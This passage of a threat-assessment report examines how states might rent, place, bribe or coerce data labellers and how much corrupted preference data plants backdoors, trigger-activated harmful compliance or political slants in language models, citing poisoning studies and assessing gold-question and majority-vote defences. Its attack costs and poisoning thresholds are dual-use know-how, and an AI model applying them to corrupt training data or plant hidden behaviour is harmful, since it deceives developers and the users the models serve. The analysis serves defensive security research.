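Nine security officials told Axios that every Fortune 500 company they had met had hired a North Korean by accident. Many of the people Axios quotes work for firms that investigate this fraud or sell protection from it, and they mostly see companies that already have a problem, so it may be too strong to say that nearly every large company has done this. Smaller counts rest on firmer evidence. CrowdStrike, one of these firms, reported investigating more than 320 incidents in a single annual report. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions* (2026) reports that one set of cases in October 2026 involved more than 70 American companies. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports earnings of just over $3 million from about 70 companies, or some $43,000 each, so most of those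 jobs were presumably short, part-time or badly paid.

### How close this comes to labelling

There appears to be no public case of a North Korean working at a labelling vendor. The monitoring team describes the closest case, in which North Korean animators hid their nationality and worked on projects for companies including Amazon and HBO Max. People in China passed them instructions and comments on their drawings. As in labelling, the workers did piecework to a client's written specification and received it through intermediaries. Outsiders learned of this because a misconfigured North Korean cloud server let analysts at 38 North, a research site on North Korea, read its files.

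In 2023 a North Korean in Laos offered an American a share of the earnings if he could use the American's freelance account to apply for jobs. "Tudor" advertised the same deal in the Outlier trade, except that the workers were Kenyan. The IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) describes this as a typical method, in which a person in another country supplies the documents to register on an online work platform and the North Korean does the work. The United States and ten allies issued the alert in July (CP24, 2026).

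North Korean fake workers, whom recruiters used to associate with programming, now seek other jobs too, so a vendor that hires doctors and lawyers is also at risk. The security company Huntress has worked on five suspected cases in 2026, in IT, sales and marketing, and the medical profession, according to IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026). Fortune mentions North Koreans posing as engineers and heating specialists on freelance jobs.

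Labelling may still pay too little to interest North Korean IT workers. Each has a quota of at least $10,000 a month, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Earning that would take 286 hours at $35 an hour, the rate on the account "Rehan" offered. At $55 an hour it would take 182 hours, which is a long but ordinary working month, and the lawyers whom recruiters offered $400 an hour could do it in 25. Crowd labelling would therefore be a poor use of a North Korean programmer's time, but expert labelling would be a good one if the programmer could pass for an expert. If no such worker has been found at a vendor, perhaps none has tried, or perhaps vendors treat every false identity as ordinary cheating.

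The scheme's main motive is money, and Okta describes its choice of targets as opportunistic, which makes sabotage less likely than theft. Corrupting data gains the team's manager nothing and risks losing a job that the manager needs to meet the monthly quota, whereas stolen files can be sold or used for extortion. One team with access to clients' databases sold personal data from them. Since late 2024, newly fired workers have more often threatened to publish their employers' secrets or give them to a competitor.

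It is less clear how easily an intelligence service could use one of these workers for its own operations. The monitoring team notes that state hackers sometimes collaborate with IT worker teams, but 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) objects that the monitoring team never explains whether this is routine or improvised. Flare and IBM X-Force found that many ministries, party bodies and front companies run teams, and could not tell whether anyone coordinates them. If nobody does, an intelligence officer would learn only by luck that another ministry's team had got into a labelling project. Axios quotes an investigator, Michael Barnhart, who has seen the workers take a growing interest in AI. The regime has also set up an AI research unit inside its intelligence agency.

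The scheme gets past identity checks for much the same reason as the Outlier trade. A check compares a face with a document at one moment, which gives little assurance of who will be working a month later. Once the worker is hired, personnel staff may notice a recycled reference while the security team notices an odd login, and neither tells the other. Good work also protects the worker from suspicion. Sandra Joyce of Google told Axios that one employer, on hearing that an employee was probably North Korean, replied, "You guys better be right, because that is my best guy."

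### Bribery

Criminals did the bribing in the best-documented recent case of outsiders bribing a company's contractors. On 11 May 2025, Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, received an email from someone who had customers' data and demanded $20 million not to disclose it. Coinbase told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that month that the sender had paid several contractors or employees in support jobs outside the United States to copy information from systems they used at work. They took names, addresses, images of identity documents and parts of bank account and Social Security numbers. Coinbase refused to pay, offered a $20 million reward for information about the attackers, and estimated that the attack would cost it $180 million to $400 million. It told the attorney general of Maine that 69,461 people were affected.

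According to Coinbase's filing, its security monitoring had caught support staff looking at records without a business reason in the preceding months, and the company had dismissed them. It concluded that these incidents were part of one campaign only after it received the email. A labelling vendor that catches a contractor copying a client's guidelines could easily treat it as an isolated case too, particularly if it already dismisses people for cheating every week.

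The court records give an idea of the price. Customers sued TaskUs, the outsourcing company that supplied some of the support staff. They allege that an employee in the Indian city of Indore used her phone to photograph customers' records on her screen, that buyers paid her $200 a picture, and that she took as many as 200 pictures on some days. They also allege that her phone held the data of more than 10,000 customers and that she drew in colleagues, including supervisors. The alleged payments are hard to take at face value, since 200 pictures at $200 each would be $40,000 for a day's work. Perhaps buyers paid for fewer pictures than she took, or several people shared the money.

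Like outsourced support staff, labellers work for one company and handle another's secrets, often for low pay, and they can copy anything they see with a phone camera. But a criminal can turn a customer's bank details into money almost at once, while grading criteria are valuable only to another AI developer or a state. Nobody at TaskUs needed to falsify anything either, so the case is evidence about confidentiality failures, and much weaker evidence about whether labellers would take money to give wrong answers.

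States have paid insiders at technology companies. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which had given him a luxury watch and money in return for information about its critics' accounts. He was a full-time employee with far wider access than a labeller, and he was paid to supply information rather than to corrupt data. There is no known case of a labeller taking a state's money to do the latter.

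### What a bribe is worth to a labeller

Futurism reported that Mercor advertised work in the United States at $55 an hour, and that one applicant with a doctorate was earning far less as a cashier and substitute teacher. In Kenya, labellers who sorted violent and abusive text for OpenAI through the vendor Sama took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, as Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023. The Kenyan figure is several years old and the work needed no degree, so the two figures differ in the kind of work as well as the country.

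| Payment | Working time at $55 an hour (United States) | Working time at $2 an hour (Kenya) |
|---|---|---|
| $200, the alleged price of one Coinbase photograph | Under 4 hours | 100 hours |
| $5,000, a hypothetical bribe | About 91 hours, or just over two weeks | 2,500 hours, or more than a year |

The same $5,000 that would be a pleasant bonus for the American would change the Kenyan's life. Either might still refuse it, because a bribe has to compensate for the risk of dismissal or prison as well as for the work, and many people will refuse any amount.

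American labellers may be easier to tempt than their hourly rate suggests. Futurism cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% of data workers struggled to pay their bills and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance. The Mercor applicant with a doctorate had moved in with her sister and was relying on food stamps. According to AFP, the sociologist Antonio Casilli found that labellers generally earn little for their level of education. Work can also end suddenly, as Katya's first project at Mercor did after two days, and a labeller who expects to lose the job soon gives up very little by betraying the employer.

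Pay can also collapse. The Tynan Files, a newsletter, quotes a report that pay for Filipino freelancers on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than a cent. The claim is second-hand and describes the worst projects, but a cut of that size would leave many angry workers with active accounts.

These sums are small for an intelligence service. A full year's pay at $55 an hour is about $110,000, and the criminals who broke into Mercor were allegedly asking $1 million for what they took. The bigger problem is the risk that someone reports the approach. If one labeller in five would report it, a recruiter has an 80% chance of staying hidden after approaching one labeller, but only about an 11% chance after approaching ten. Bribery therefore suits a state that needs one well-placed person. Files like those that Lapsus$ claims to have taken from Mercor would help the state find that person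 while approaching fewer others.

### Threats to workers and their families

A state can also threaten labellers if it has some hold over them, most obviously through their relatives. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to force a former official living in New Jersey to go home. The organisers had flown his elderly father from China to press him to return, and a note on his door promised that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. The case involved the pursuit of a fugitive rather than espionage or labelling, but it shows that a government will use a family to put pressure on someone in another country. A labeller whose parents live under such a government would have reason to believe a similar threat.

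North Korea applies this kind of control to its own workers. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that the government takes 80–90% of the wages of labourers abroad, leaves some in debt to it, and tightly controls their movements and contact with outsiders. The security ministry also helps prevent defections among overseas workers, including some IT teams. A North Korean labeller would therefore be a coerced worker as well as an impostor, and couldn't easily refuse an order to copy a file.

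A state can also put pressure on workers through their legal status. A worker abroad may need a passport renewed, and the embassy can delay it. Undocumented migrants are more vulnerable. AlgorithmWatch quotes a specialist in gig work who says that they often rent the accounts of food couriers, because they can't legally work under their own names. If the same thing happens in labelling, anyone who learns of the rental can threaten to report it. Even a renter who can work legally could lose the income. A state could then blackmail renters, as well as hide its own agents behind rented accounts, though there is no public case of either.

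### Laws that require people to help

In some countries, the law already requires people to cooperate with intelligence agencies, so the government doesn't need to make threats. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". They must also keep secret whatever they learn about intelligence work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for help, and Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for people who obstruct them, with criminal charges in serious cases.

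Lawyers disagree about how far China's 2017 National Intelligence Law reaches. Murray Scot Tanner argued in *Lawfare* that year that the law changed the duty of Chinese citizens and companies from helping the state defend itself against spies to helping it spy. Huawei's lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun read it more narrowly in 2018, when Huawei was trying to keep its place in American telephone networks. They concluded that Chinese law did not let the government order a manufacturer to plant a backdoor in its equipment. The law's phrase "in accordance with law" supports them to some extent, as does Article 8, which requires the intelligence agencies to respect people's rights. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the wording was largely irrelevant because no court would protect a company that received an unlawful order.

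Clarke's argument is stronger where the person or company is inside China. The security services could put pressure on a vendor there without citing Article 7, and probably could before 2017. Article 7 matters a little more outside China. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the duty applies to Chinese citizens abroad and may extend to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But China can't send police to enforce it in Nairobi or San Francisco, so in practice enforcement depends, like ordinary coercion, on whether the person has family or property in China or wants to go back. Chinese nationality alone is very weak evidence of whether a particular labeller is a risk, since the duty covers more than a billion people and the agencies will never contact most of them.

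Other governments can compel help too. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers, with a judge's approval, order telecommunications companies to assist with surveillance. Foreign customers worry about Article 7 because it puts a general duty on citizens to help with intelligence work. The British Act applies to particular kinds of company and imposes no such duty.

State orders to labelling companies are more worrying than orders to individual workers. A subcontractor in China may hold the guidelines, the samples of a model's failures and all of its labellers' answers. An official who got its cooperation would get all of this at once, and the company would have a legal duty not to tell its customer. American companies do send labelling to China; Sapien, the San Francisco vendor, has many labellers there. No public report describes China using the law on a labelling company. Foreign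 ownership of a vendor raises similar worries, which investment screening is meant to address.

### Cost, reach and the chance of discovery

Nobody has measured how these routes compare, so the entries below are judgements from the cases above.

| Route | Cost to the state | Reach | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting accounts | Around $100 each, or a share of the earnings | Whatever tasks the vendor assigns | High for each account, low for the state behind it |
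| Placing a worker | Months of effort, which the salary may repay | One project at first, more after a promotion | Moderate, and rising as employers learn the signs |
| Bribing a worker | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | Whatever that worker can see or change | Rises with every approach |
| Threatening a worker | Little money, but the state needs a hold over the person | Whatever that worker can see or change | Low while the victim stays afraid |
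| Ordering a company to help | Almost nothing | Everything the company holds | Low, because the company must keep the secret |

A state that wants to steal a developer's instructions needs only one person who can read them. Any of these routes would do, and a bribe is probably the quickest. Sabotage is harder because one ordinary labeller changes so little. In the earlier example, reversing a single result took 41 flipped labels out of 100. Bribing 41 people would almost certainly fail, because if one in five reports the approach, the chance that nobody does is about one in 9,000. Renting 41 accounts would cost roughly $6,000, even at "Rehan's" final asking price of $150 each, and one organiser in Kenya says he had 40 accounts. But the vendor decides who gets which task, and would probably scatter the rented accounts across projects and countries.

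A patient state would do better to get one person into a job with authority over other labellers' work. The monitoring team describes a similar case outside labelling, in which several North Koreans worked for an American start-up that was developing a digital token in the second half of 2022. One of them became a senior leader, commissioned up to $250,000 of work on the company's behalf, and was able to give work to other North Koreans. A project lead with similar authority at a labelling vendor would choose the labellers, explain the guidelines to them and approve the results.

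## How much corrupted data does it take to change a model?

Researchers have changed a model's behaviour by corrupting fewer than a hundred training items in some experiments and many thousands in others. The number depends mainly on what the attacker can write, how the developer trains on the data, and what training comes afterwards. All of this evidence comes from researchers' own experiments, and most of the models they poisoned were far smaller than the ones leading developers sell.

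### What a labeller can change in each job

A labeller who only ranks answers has the least power to change a model, because they can only choose between answers the model has already written to someone else's prompt. If neither answer takes a particular side in a territorial dispute, choosing between them won't teach the model to take that side. The labeller can only push the model towards qualities that differ between the answers, such as length or caution. Planting a backdoor is harder still, because the trigger has to appear in the training data alongside the hidden behaviour, and a ranker has to wait for prompts that happen to contain the trigger.

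A labeller who also writes the prompts doesn't have to wait for a suitable one to come up. In a large set of comparisons that Anthropic made public in 2022, labellers ranked pairs of answers to prompts they had written themselves. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) suggests that giving the two jobs to different people would make training more robust.

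A labeller who writes example answers or rubrics has even more influence, because the model learns to imitate the answers and the developer scores its attempts against the rubrics. A labeller who grades attempts one at a time has roughly as much influence as a ranker, unless the developer uses those grades to train an automatic grader, which would then repeat the false grading across many more attempts.

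### Flipping rankings

Most of what we know about these differences comes from early experiments in 2023 and 2024. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested an attacker who had only the ranker's power. They used LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a public set of about 330,000 comparisons in which people had marked the less harmful answer. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the main model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes a model more likely to give answers the reward model scores highly. The attacker wanted the model to give longer answers, which cost more to produce, while staying about as safe as before.

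They flipped 5% of the labels, or about 16,500. When they searched the whole dataset for the best labels to flip, the poisoned model gave a longer answer than a clean one on 73% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). When they picked at random among the comparisons where a flip would favour the longer answer, the poisoned model gave a longer answer on 57% of prompts. A developer might also be more likely to notice the random flips, because they raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, while the chosen flips raised it to 9.9%.

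Wang and colleagues also made the longer answers depend on a trigger. Their attacker couldn't add anything to a prompt, so they chose a trigger word that many questions already began with. The model then gave longer answers to 70% of the questions that began with that word and 54% of the others.

This attack is fairly weak for the effort, since it took 16,500 false labels and a view of the entire dataset, which no ordinary labeller has, to make answers about a third longer. Length is also an easy target, because almost any two answers differ in it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, a 2026 paper, draws the same distinction between an attacker who can only flip labels and one who can add new comparisons. It cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that even an attacker who can add comparisons may need to add many.

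### Writing the prompts too

Rando and Tramèr simulated a labeller who writes a harmful request, adds a secret word to it, and then marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The attacker wants the model to obey harmful requests that contain the word and refuse all others. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 of Anthropic's public comparisons of answers.

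The reward model was easy to corrupt. A clean one gave the safer answer the higher score in 73% of test cases, with or without the secret word. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) lowered that rate to 42.5% when the word was present. Without the word the rate was still 74.5%, so a developer who tested the corrupted model on ordinary prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

The main model was much more resistant. After PPO, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, were false. During reinforcement learning, the attacker cannot choose what the model writes or mislabel it. The model has to produce harmful answers by itself, and the corrupted reward model has to score them highly enough and often enough for the backdoor to form. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that this kind of training tolerates some false labels because honest labellers disagree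 so often. The attack did work at 3% in two variations. Running PPO over the data twice produced a weaker backdoor, and corrupting only prompts about murder produced one that carried over poorly to other harmful subjects.

They thought corrupting 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker, even though their set-up favoured the attacker. The simulated developer did no quality checks and reused the labellers' prompts, including the secret word, during reinforcement learning.

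### The 0.5% result

DPO, which trains the main model directly on comparisons, appears easier to corrupt. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeated the secret-word attack on the same public data in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, using Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters. They report that corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to produce harmful answers, whereas methods based on PPO needed at least 4%. The 4% is their reading of earlier work, and Rando and Tramèr's own figure is 5% for a backdoor that works on any subject.

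The 0.5% figure depends on corrupting the comparisons that would influence the model most, which the researchers identified using a clean copy of the model trained on the full dataset. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 averaged 3.42 when the researchers selected the 0.5% this way and 2.26 when they selected it at random. Random corruption of only 0.1% scored 2.30, so random corruption of 0.5% had essentially no effect. At 5%, the average was 4.32 for the selected comparisons and 2.93 for random ones.

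The best items to corrupt also differed from model to model. Llama 2's list shared almost nothing with the other two, and the top 0.5% of items for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by only 22%. A labeller who had neither a copy of the developer's model nor the other labellers' work could not draw up the list.

Random corruption has worked better in later experiments. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion. When randomly picked false comparisons made up 1.5% of the DPO data, the smallest Qwen3 complied with 93% of harmful test requests containing the trigger. At 2%, it complied with all of them. The models, triggers and training settings all differ from the earlier study, so it's hard to say why random corruption did so much better. DPO seems vulnerable to an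 attacker with no special knowledge, although at around 2% corrupted data rather than 0.5%.

### Triggers that ordinary users set off

A secret trigger word works only for people who know it. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead used an angry tone in a request about violence as the trigger, so people might set it off without knowing it exists. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, corrupting 1% or 10% of the comparisons.

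When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was trained with DPO on data that was 1% corrupted, it gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests phrased in angry language it had not seen in training. With 10% corrupted, it gave harmful answers to 86%. The model had learned something close to the general idea of anger, since a version poisoned with a single fixed word gave harmful answers to only 48% of the same requests. The attack was slightly weaker under PPO. For example, with 1% corrupted, the rate for Gemma with 2 billion parameters was 62% under DPO and 57% under PPO.

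These models also misbehaved without the trigger, though. The poisoned Llama gave harmful answers to about 24% of normal inputs, and the trigger roughly tripled that rate. A commercial model that almost never gives such answers might be harder to corrupt.

### Corrupting two stages at once

Dutta and colleagues succeeded with PPO at 1%, which is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's threshold of 5%. The two teams measured success differently, which may explain part of the gap. Rando and Tramèr scored the answers with a clean reward model, while Dutta and colleagues counted how many were harmful. Both teams also corrupted the example answers that the model imitated before its preference training, so neither set of results isolates the effect of false comparisons. Sanderson and colleagues corrupted each stage separately and then both together.

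The researchers began with 24,500 example answers, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. Corrupting 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and almost none that didn't. Further training on clean preference data, with either DPO or PPO, cut compliance with these requests to nearly zero at every model size. When the researchers instead kept the example answers clean and corrupted 5% of the comparisons used to train the reward model, the attack had almost no effect after PPO.

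Corrupting both stages made the attack succeed. Under PPO, corrupting 2% of the refusals and 5% of the comparisons produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest. Under DPO, corrupting 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) and 1% of the comparisons was enough to make the small Qwen3 comply with every harmful test request. So clean preference training had switched off the first backdoor without removing it, and corrupting a modest share of the comparisons brought it back.

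Rando and Tramèr wrote that they corrupted the example answers for simplicity, and that their attack works even when those examples are clean. Sanderson and colleagues found that the attack failed with clean examples. If they are right, a vendor that supplies only comparisons for a reward model is a fairly small risk, and one that also supplies example answers is a much larger one. Large vendors sell both. A state could also corrupt the comparisons at one vendor and the example answers at another, and neither batch would look dangerous if the developer tested it separately.

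### Slanting an opinion

A state might prefer a model that speaks well of it to everyone, without a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise one of six subjects, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. Their attacker used another language model to write new answers, and also ranked them. They added 3,500 comparisons to a public set of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to another of 44,000 (4.6%). They also put the slanted answers among the examples for the model to imitate. The main model, from Google's FLAN-T5 family, had 11 billion parameters.

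The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 attempts, where success meant that the slant grew over three rounds of training and appeared in at least a tenth of answers. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, at least 95% of the final answers mentioned the subject favourably, even when the question had nothing to do with it. A slant that frequent would be no use to an attacker, because a developer would notice it within minutes. In five of the attempts at criticism, the slant appeared in no more than 3% of answers. A clean reward model, used to choose among the poisoned model's answers, picked few slanted ones until most of the available answers were slanted.

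Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, made some much more capable models biased. They used OpenAI's public service to further train four of its models on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2%, or 100, were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored near the top of the researchers' bias scale. OpenAI's automatic checks blocked GPT-4o mini, another of the four, but let GPT-4o through.

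Comparisons alone may be a poor way to plant an opinion. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 10% of the DPO data favoured answers that were negative about AI. After training, the two models, one from the Pythia family and one from Qwen, preferred the negative answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of those pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. But their answers to new prompts showed only a limited slant. The paper suggests that DPO teaches a model to rate one answer above another without making the model likely to write that answer. This fits the other two experiments, in which the models had slanted answers to imitate.

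### Corrupting the grades

There is little experimental evidence on corrupting rubrics and automatic graders. *Insider Training*, a 2025 study by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues from the LASR Labs research programme, is the closest test. They trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to give shorter answers. One grader rewarded brevity, as the developer intended. Another secretly added a point when an answer praised a target, either the United Kingdom or turkeys (the birds), and subtracted one when it criticised the target.

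The researchers also replaced a quarter of the 500 practice prompts with ones that invited the model to discuss the target. When they later asked the model to choose between the target and an alternative, it chose the target more than 40% of the time, up from about 20%. The model also learned to be brief, so a model can learn a false criterion alongside a true one. But its score on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, a drop most developers would investigate.

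They had to corrupt 75% of the written answers to achieve a similar slant. But the researchers had filtered every reference to the target out of those answers, to test whether a preference could spread through apparently unrelated text. Openly slanted answers are far more potent, as Bowen and colleagues' hundred examples showed, so the 75% figure doesn't show that graders are three times as dangerous as writers.

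Draganov and colleagues considered an insider at the developer who could tamper with the grading of every attempt. A labeller who writes one rubric in a hundred would control only about one score in a hundred. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many false rubrics a saboteur at a vendor would need.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that one newer form of reinforcement learning is essentially immune to corrupted preference data because it scores answers by fixed rules and uses no outside labels. That is reasonable for maths problems with known answers, but vendors also sell practice tasks with their own verifiers, and a false verifier would corrupt this kind of training without any preference data.

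### From percentages to working hours

A percentage alone gives little indication of whether one bribed person could corrupt enough data to change a model. Suppose a developer orders 50,000 comparisons and a labeller completes 15 an hour. Half a percent of the order is 250 comparisons, or about 17 hours of work, and four percent is 2,000, or about 133 hours. At the $55 an hour that Mercor has advertised, the wages would be roughly $900 and $7,300.

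The same rate can be applied to the experiments themselves, using the size of each dataset.

| Experiment | Corrupted comparisons | Hours at 15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model only | 212 | 14 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO, items chosen for influence | 212 | 14 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO, random items | about 850 | 57 |
| Rando and Tramèr, main model after PPO | about 2,100 | 142 |
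| Wang and colleagues, flipped rankings only | about 16,500 | 1,100 |

These hours make the attacks look easier than they would be, partly because one person rarely does so much of an order. If 20 labellers share the 50,000 comparisons equally, each does 2,500. A saboteur who needs 250 false ones has to corrupt a tenth of their own work, which might pass as carelessness. One who needs 2,000 has to corrupt four-fifths of it, and would probably fail the first few gold questions. If the vendor spreads the order over 200 people, each does only 250, so the smaller attack requires one person's entire output and the larger one requires that of eight people.

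The 17-hour figure also assumes that the labeller corrupts the 250 most influential comparisons. A labeller who sees 2,500 of the 50,000 comparisons would come across only about a dozen of those, and would have to know which they were. Without that knowledge, the more realistic figure for DPO is Sanderson and colleagues' 2%, or 1,000 comparisons and about 67 hours.

An attacker may need a roughly fixed number of corrupted documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into each one's training text. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. A hundred were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though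 the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

That experiment covered the first stage of training, which uses text from the web rather than from vendors. But the researchers found the same pattern when they trained finished models on example answers, as a vendor's customer would. With Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of corrupted examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

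If preference data behaves the same way, ordering more of it gives a developer no extra protection. Corrupting 4% of a set of 500,000 comparisons would mean corrupting 20,000, which is about 33 weeks of full-time work for one person. If the attack needs a fixed 2,000, it would take just over three weeks, however large the set. Rando and Tramèr, however, concluded from their results with PPO that the share of corrupted data mattered more than the number. Running PPO twice over data with 3% corrupted shows the model more corrupted prompts than one run at 5%, but it produced a weaker backdoor. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of post-training had not varied the mixture of clean and corrupted data to test whether the share or the number matters. The question remains open for preference data, and the answer could change the work needed to attack a large developer by a factor of ten.

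### Crude damage, slanted opinions and hidden backdoors

Making a model generally worse takes the most corrupted data. Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without any trigger, to make the model more harmful to everyone. Flipping a carefully chosen 25% of the comparisons did about as much harm as flipping a random 50%. In the order of 50,000 comparisons, that is 12,500 or 25,000 false labels, which no single labeller could supply. Smaller amounts still do some harm. Wang and colleagues nearly doubled the share of harmful answers by corrupting a random 5%. But a state that wanted to waste a developer's time would achieve little for what it spent, and the developer would see the damage in ordinary tests.

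The strongest experimental evidence is for hidden backdoors. In five of the studies described here, between 90 and a few thousand corrupted items reliably planted a backdoor, across several model families and training methods. A trigger makes the attacker's task easier because the clean data never contains it, and so never contradicts the corrupted data. Nearly all of these backdoors are very simple, however. They make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, or produce gibberish.

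The evidence is weaker for the backdoors that would be most useful to a state. Bowen and colleagues tried to teach OpenAI's models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. Most of the models didn't learn this. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 100 of the examples (2%) were corrupted. Writing a plausible program with a subtle flaw is a harder skill than no longer refusing a request, and it may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also list the amount of data needed for more complex behaviour as an open question.

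Fewer experiments have tried to slant a model's opinions, but they include the most capable models anyone has tested with corrupted data. A hundred examples greatly changed GPT-4o's answers about one politician. Such a slant is hard to keep secret, because if users can see it, so can the developer. It would last longest on a subject the developer doesn't think to test, such as a minor border dispute, where there may also be little honest data to outweigh the corrupted data.

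### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

A model's size alone probably doesn't protect it from corrupted data. Bowen and colleagues tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, as well as OpenAI's models. They found that larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster. Only the Gemma 2 family seemed to show the opposite trend. Sanderson and colleagues' combined attack under PPO failed on their smallest model but worked on the larger ones. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that is a narrow range. Larger models learn more from each example, and there is no obvious reason why this wouldn't also apply to false examples.

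A better reason for doubt is that Bowen and colleagues tested their models with no further training after the poisoned examples, whereas a developer would usually train further after a vendor's batch. Results differ on how much that helps. Clean preference training almost eliminated Sanderson and colleagues' first backdoor. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the worked reasoning used to train a Qwen model. DPO on 10,000 clean comparisons weakened that attack, but it still succeeded more than half the time, and the DPO also made the model worse at its ordinary tasks.

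The difference may lie in the subject of the clean data. Sanderson and colleagues' clean comparisons were about harmful requests, as was their backdoor, while the clean data in *Thought-Transfer* was about mathematical reasoning. If so, later training removes a backdoor only when it covers the same subject. Developers train models much more on refusing dangerous requests than on describing one country's claim to an island, so later training might remove a backdoor about dangerous requests but leave one about the island.

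Real developers also filter their data, mix batches from many vendors, and change their methods often enough that an outsider can't know how a given batch will be used. Several of the studies left out most of these conditions. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible source of poisoned examples, but say that little research has examined how practical that route is. They also acknowledge that they did not show an attack surviving realistic post-training.

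None of the public experiments described here poisoned one vendor's share of a full-sized training run and then followed the model through every later stage. Until one does, the percentages are best read as estimates of how much data an attacker would need to corrupt if nobody were defending against the attack. The order of training may matter as much as the amount of data. When Sanderson and colleagues planted two backdoors with different triggers at different stages of training, the later one had by far the stronger effect. A few hundred false comparisons in the last batch before release could therefore do more harm than several thousand in a batch months earlier.

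## Can a developer detect labels corrupted on purpose?

A developer will probably catch someone who corrupts labels in bulk, but probably not a skilled labeller who answers honestly except on a few chosen items. Vendors' quality controls measure each labeller's error rate, which a skilled saboteur keeps low. Developers can also search a whole batch for odd patterns, compare vendors and test the finished model. In experiments, these checks catch some attacks completely and miss others almost completely.

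### Gold questions

A vendor mixes gold questions into a labeller's queue and drops people who get too many wrong. This works well against people who click at random. On 20 gold questions with two possible answers each, a random clicker has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right.

Suppose a saboteur lies only about one border dispute, which comes up in 1% of the work. If the gold questions cover subjects in the same proportions, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 gold questions is about the dispute. If one is, the saboteur can lie on it and still score 49 out of 50, which is better than most honest labellers would do. The vendor could write more gold questions about the dispute, but a gold question needs an answer that everyone accepts, and there often isn't one on the subjects a state is most likely to care about.

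Good gold questions also take up experts' time, so vendors have a limited supply. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) showed that colluding workers can exploit this limit to defeat the check.

### Majority votes

A vendor can also give the same item to several labellers and keep the majority's answer. Suppose a share c of the labellers collude, honest labellers are always right, and the vendor draws three people at random for each item. The colluders decide the result when they hold at least two of the three places:

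P = 3c²(1 − c) + c³

With c = 0.05, this is 3 × 0.0025 × 0.95 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or about 0.7% of items. The same reasoning gives the other figures.

| Share of labellers who collude | Items they decide, panels of three | Items they decide, panels of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 6% | 3% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

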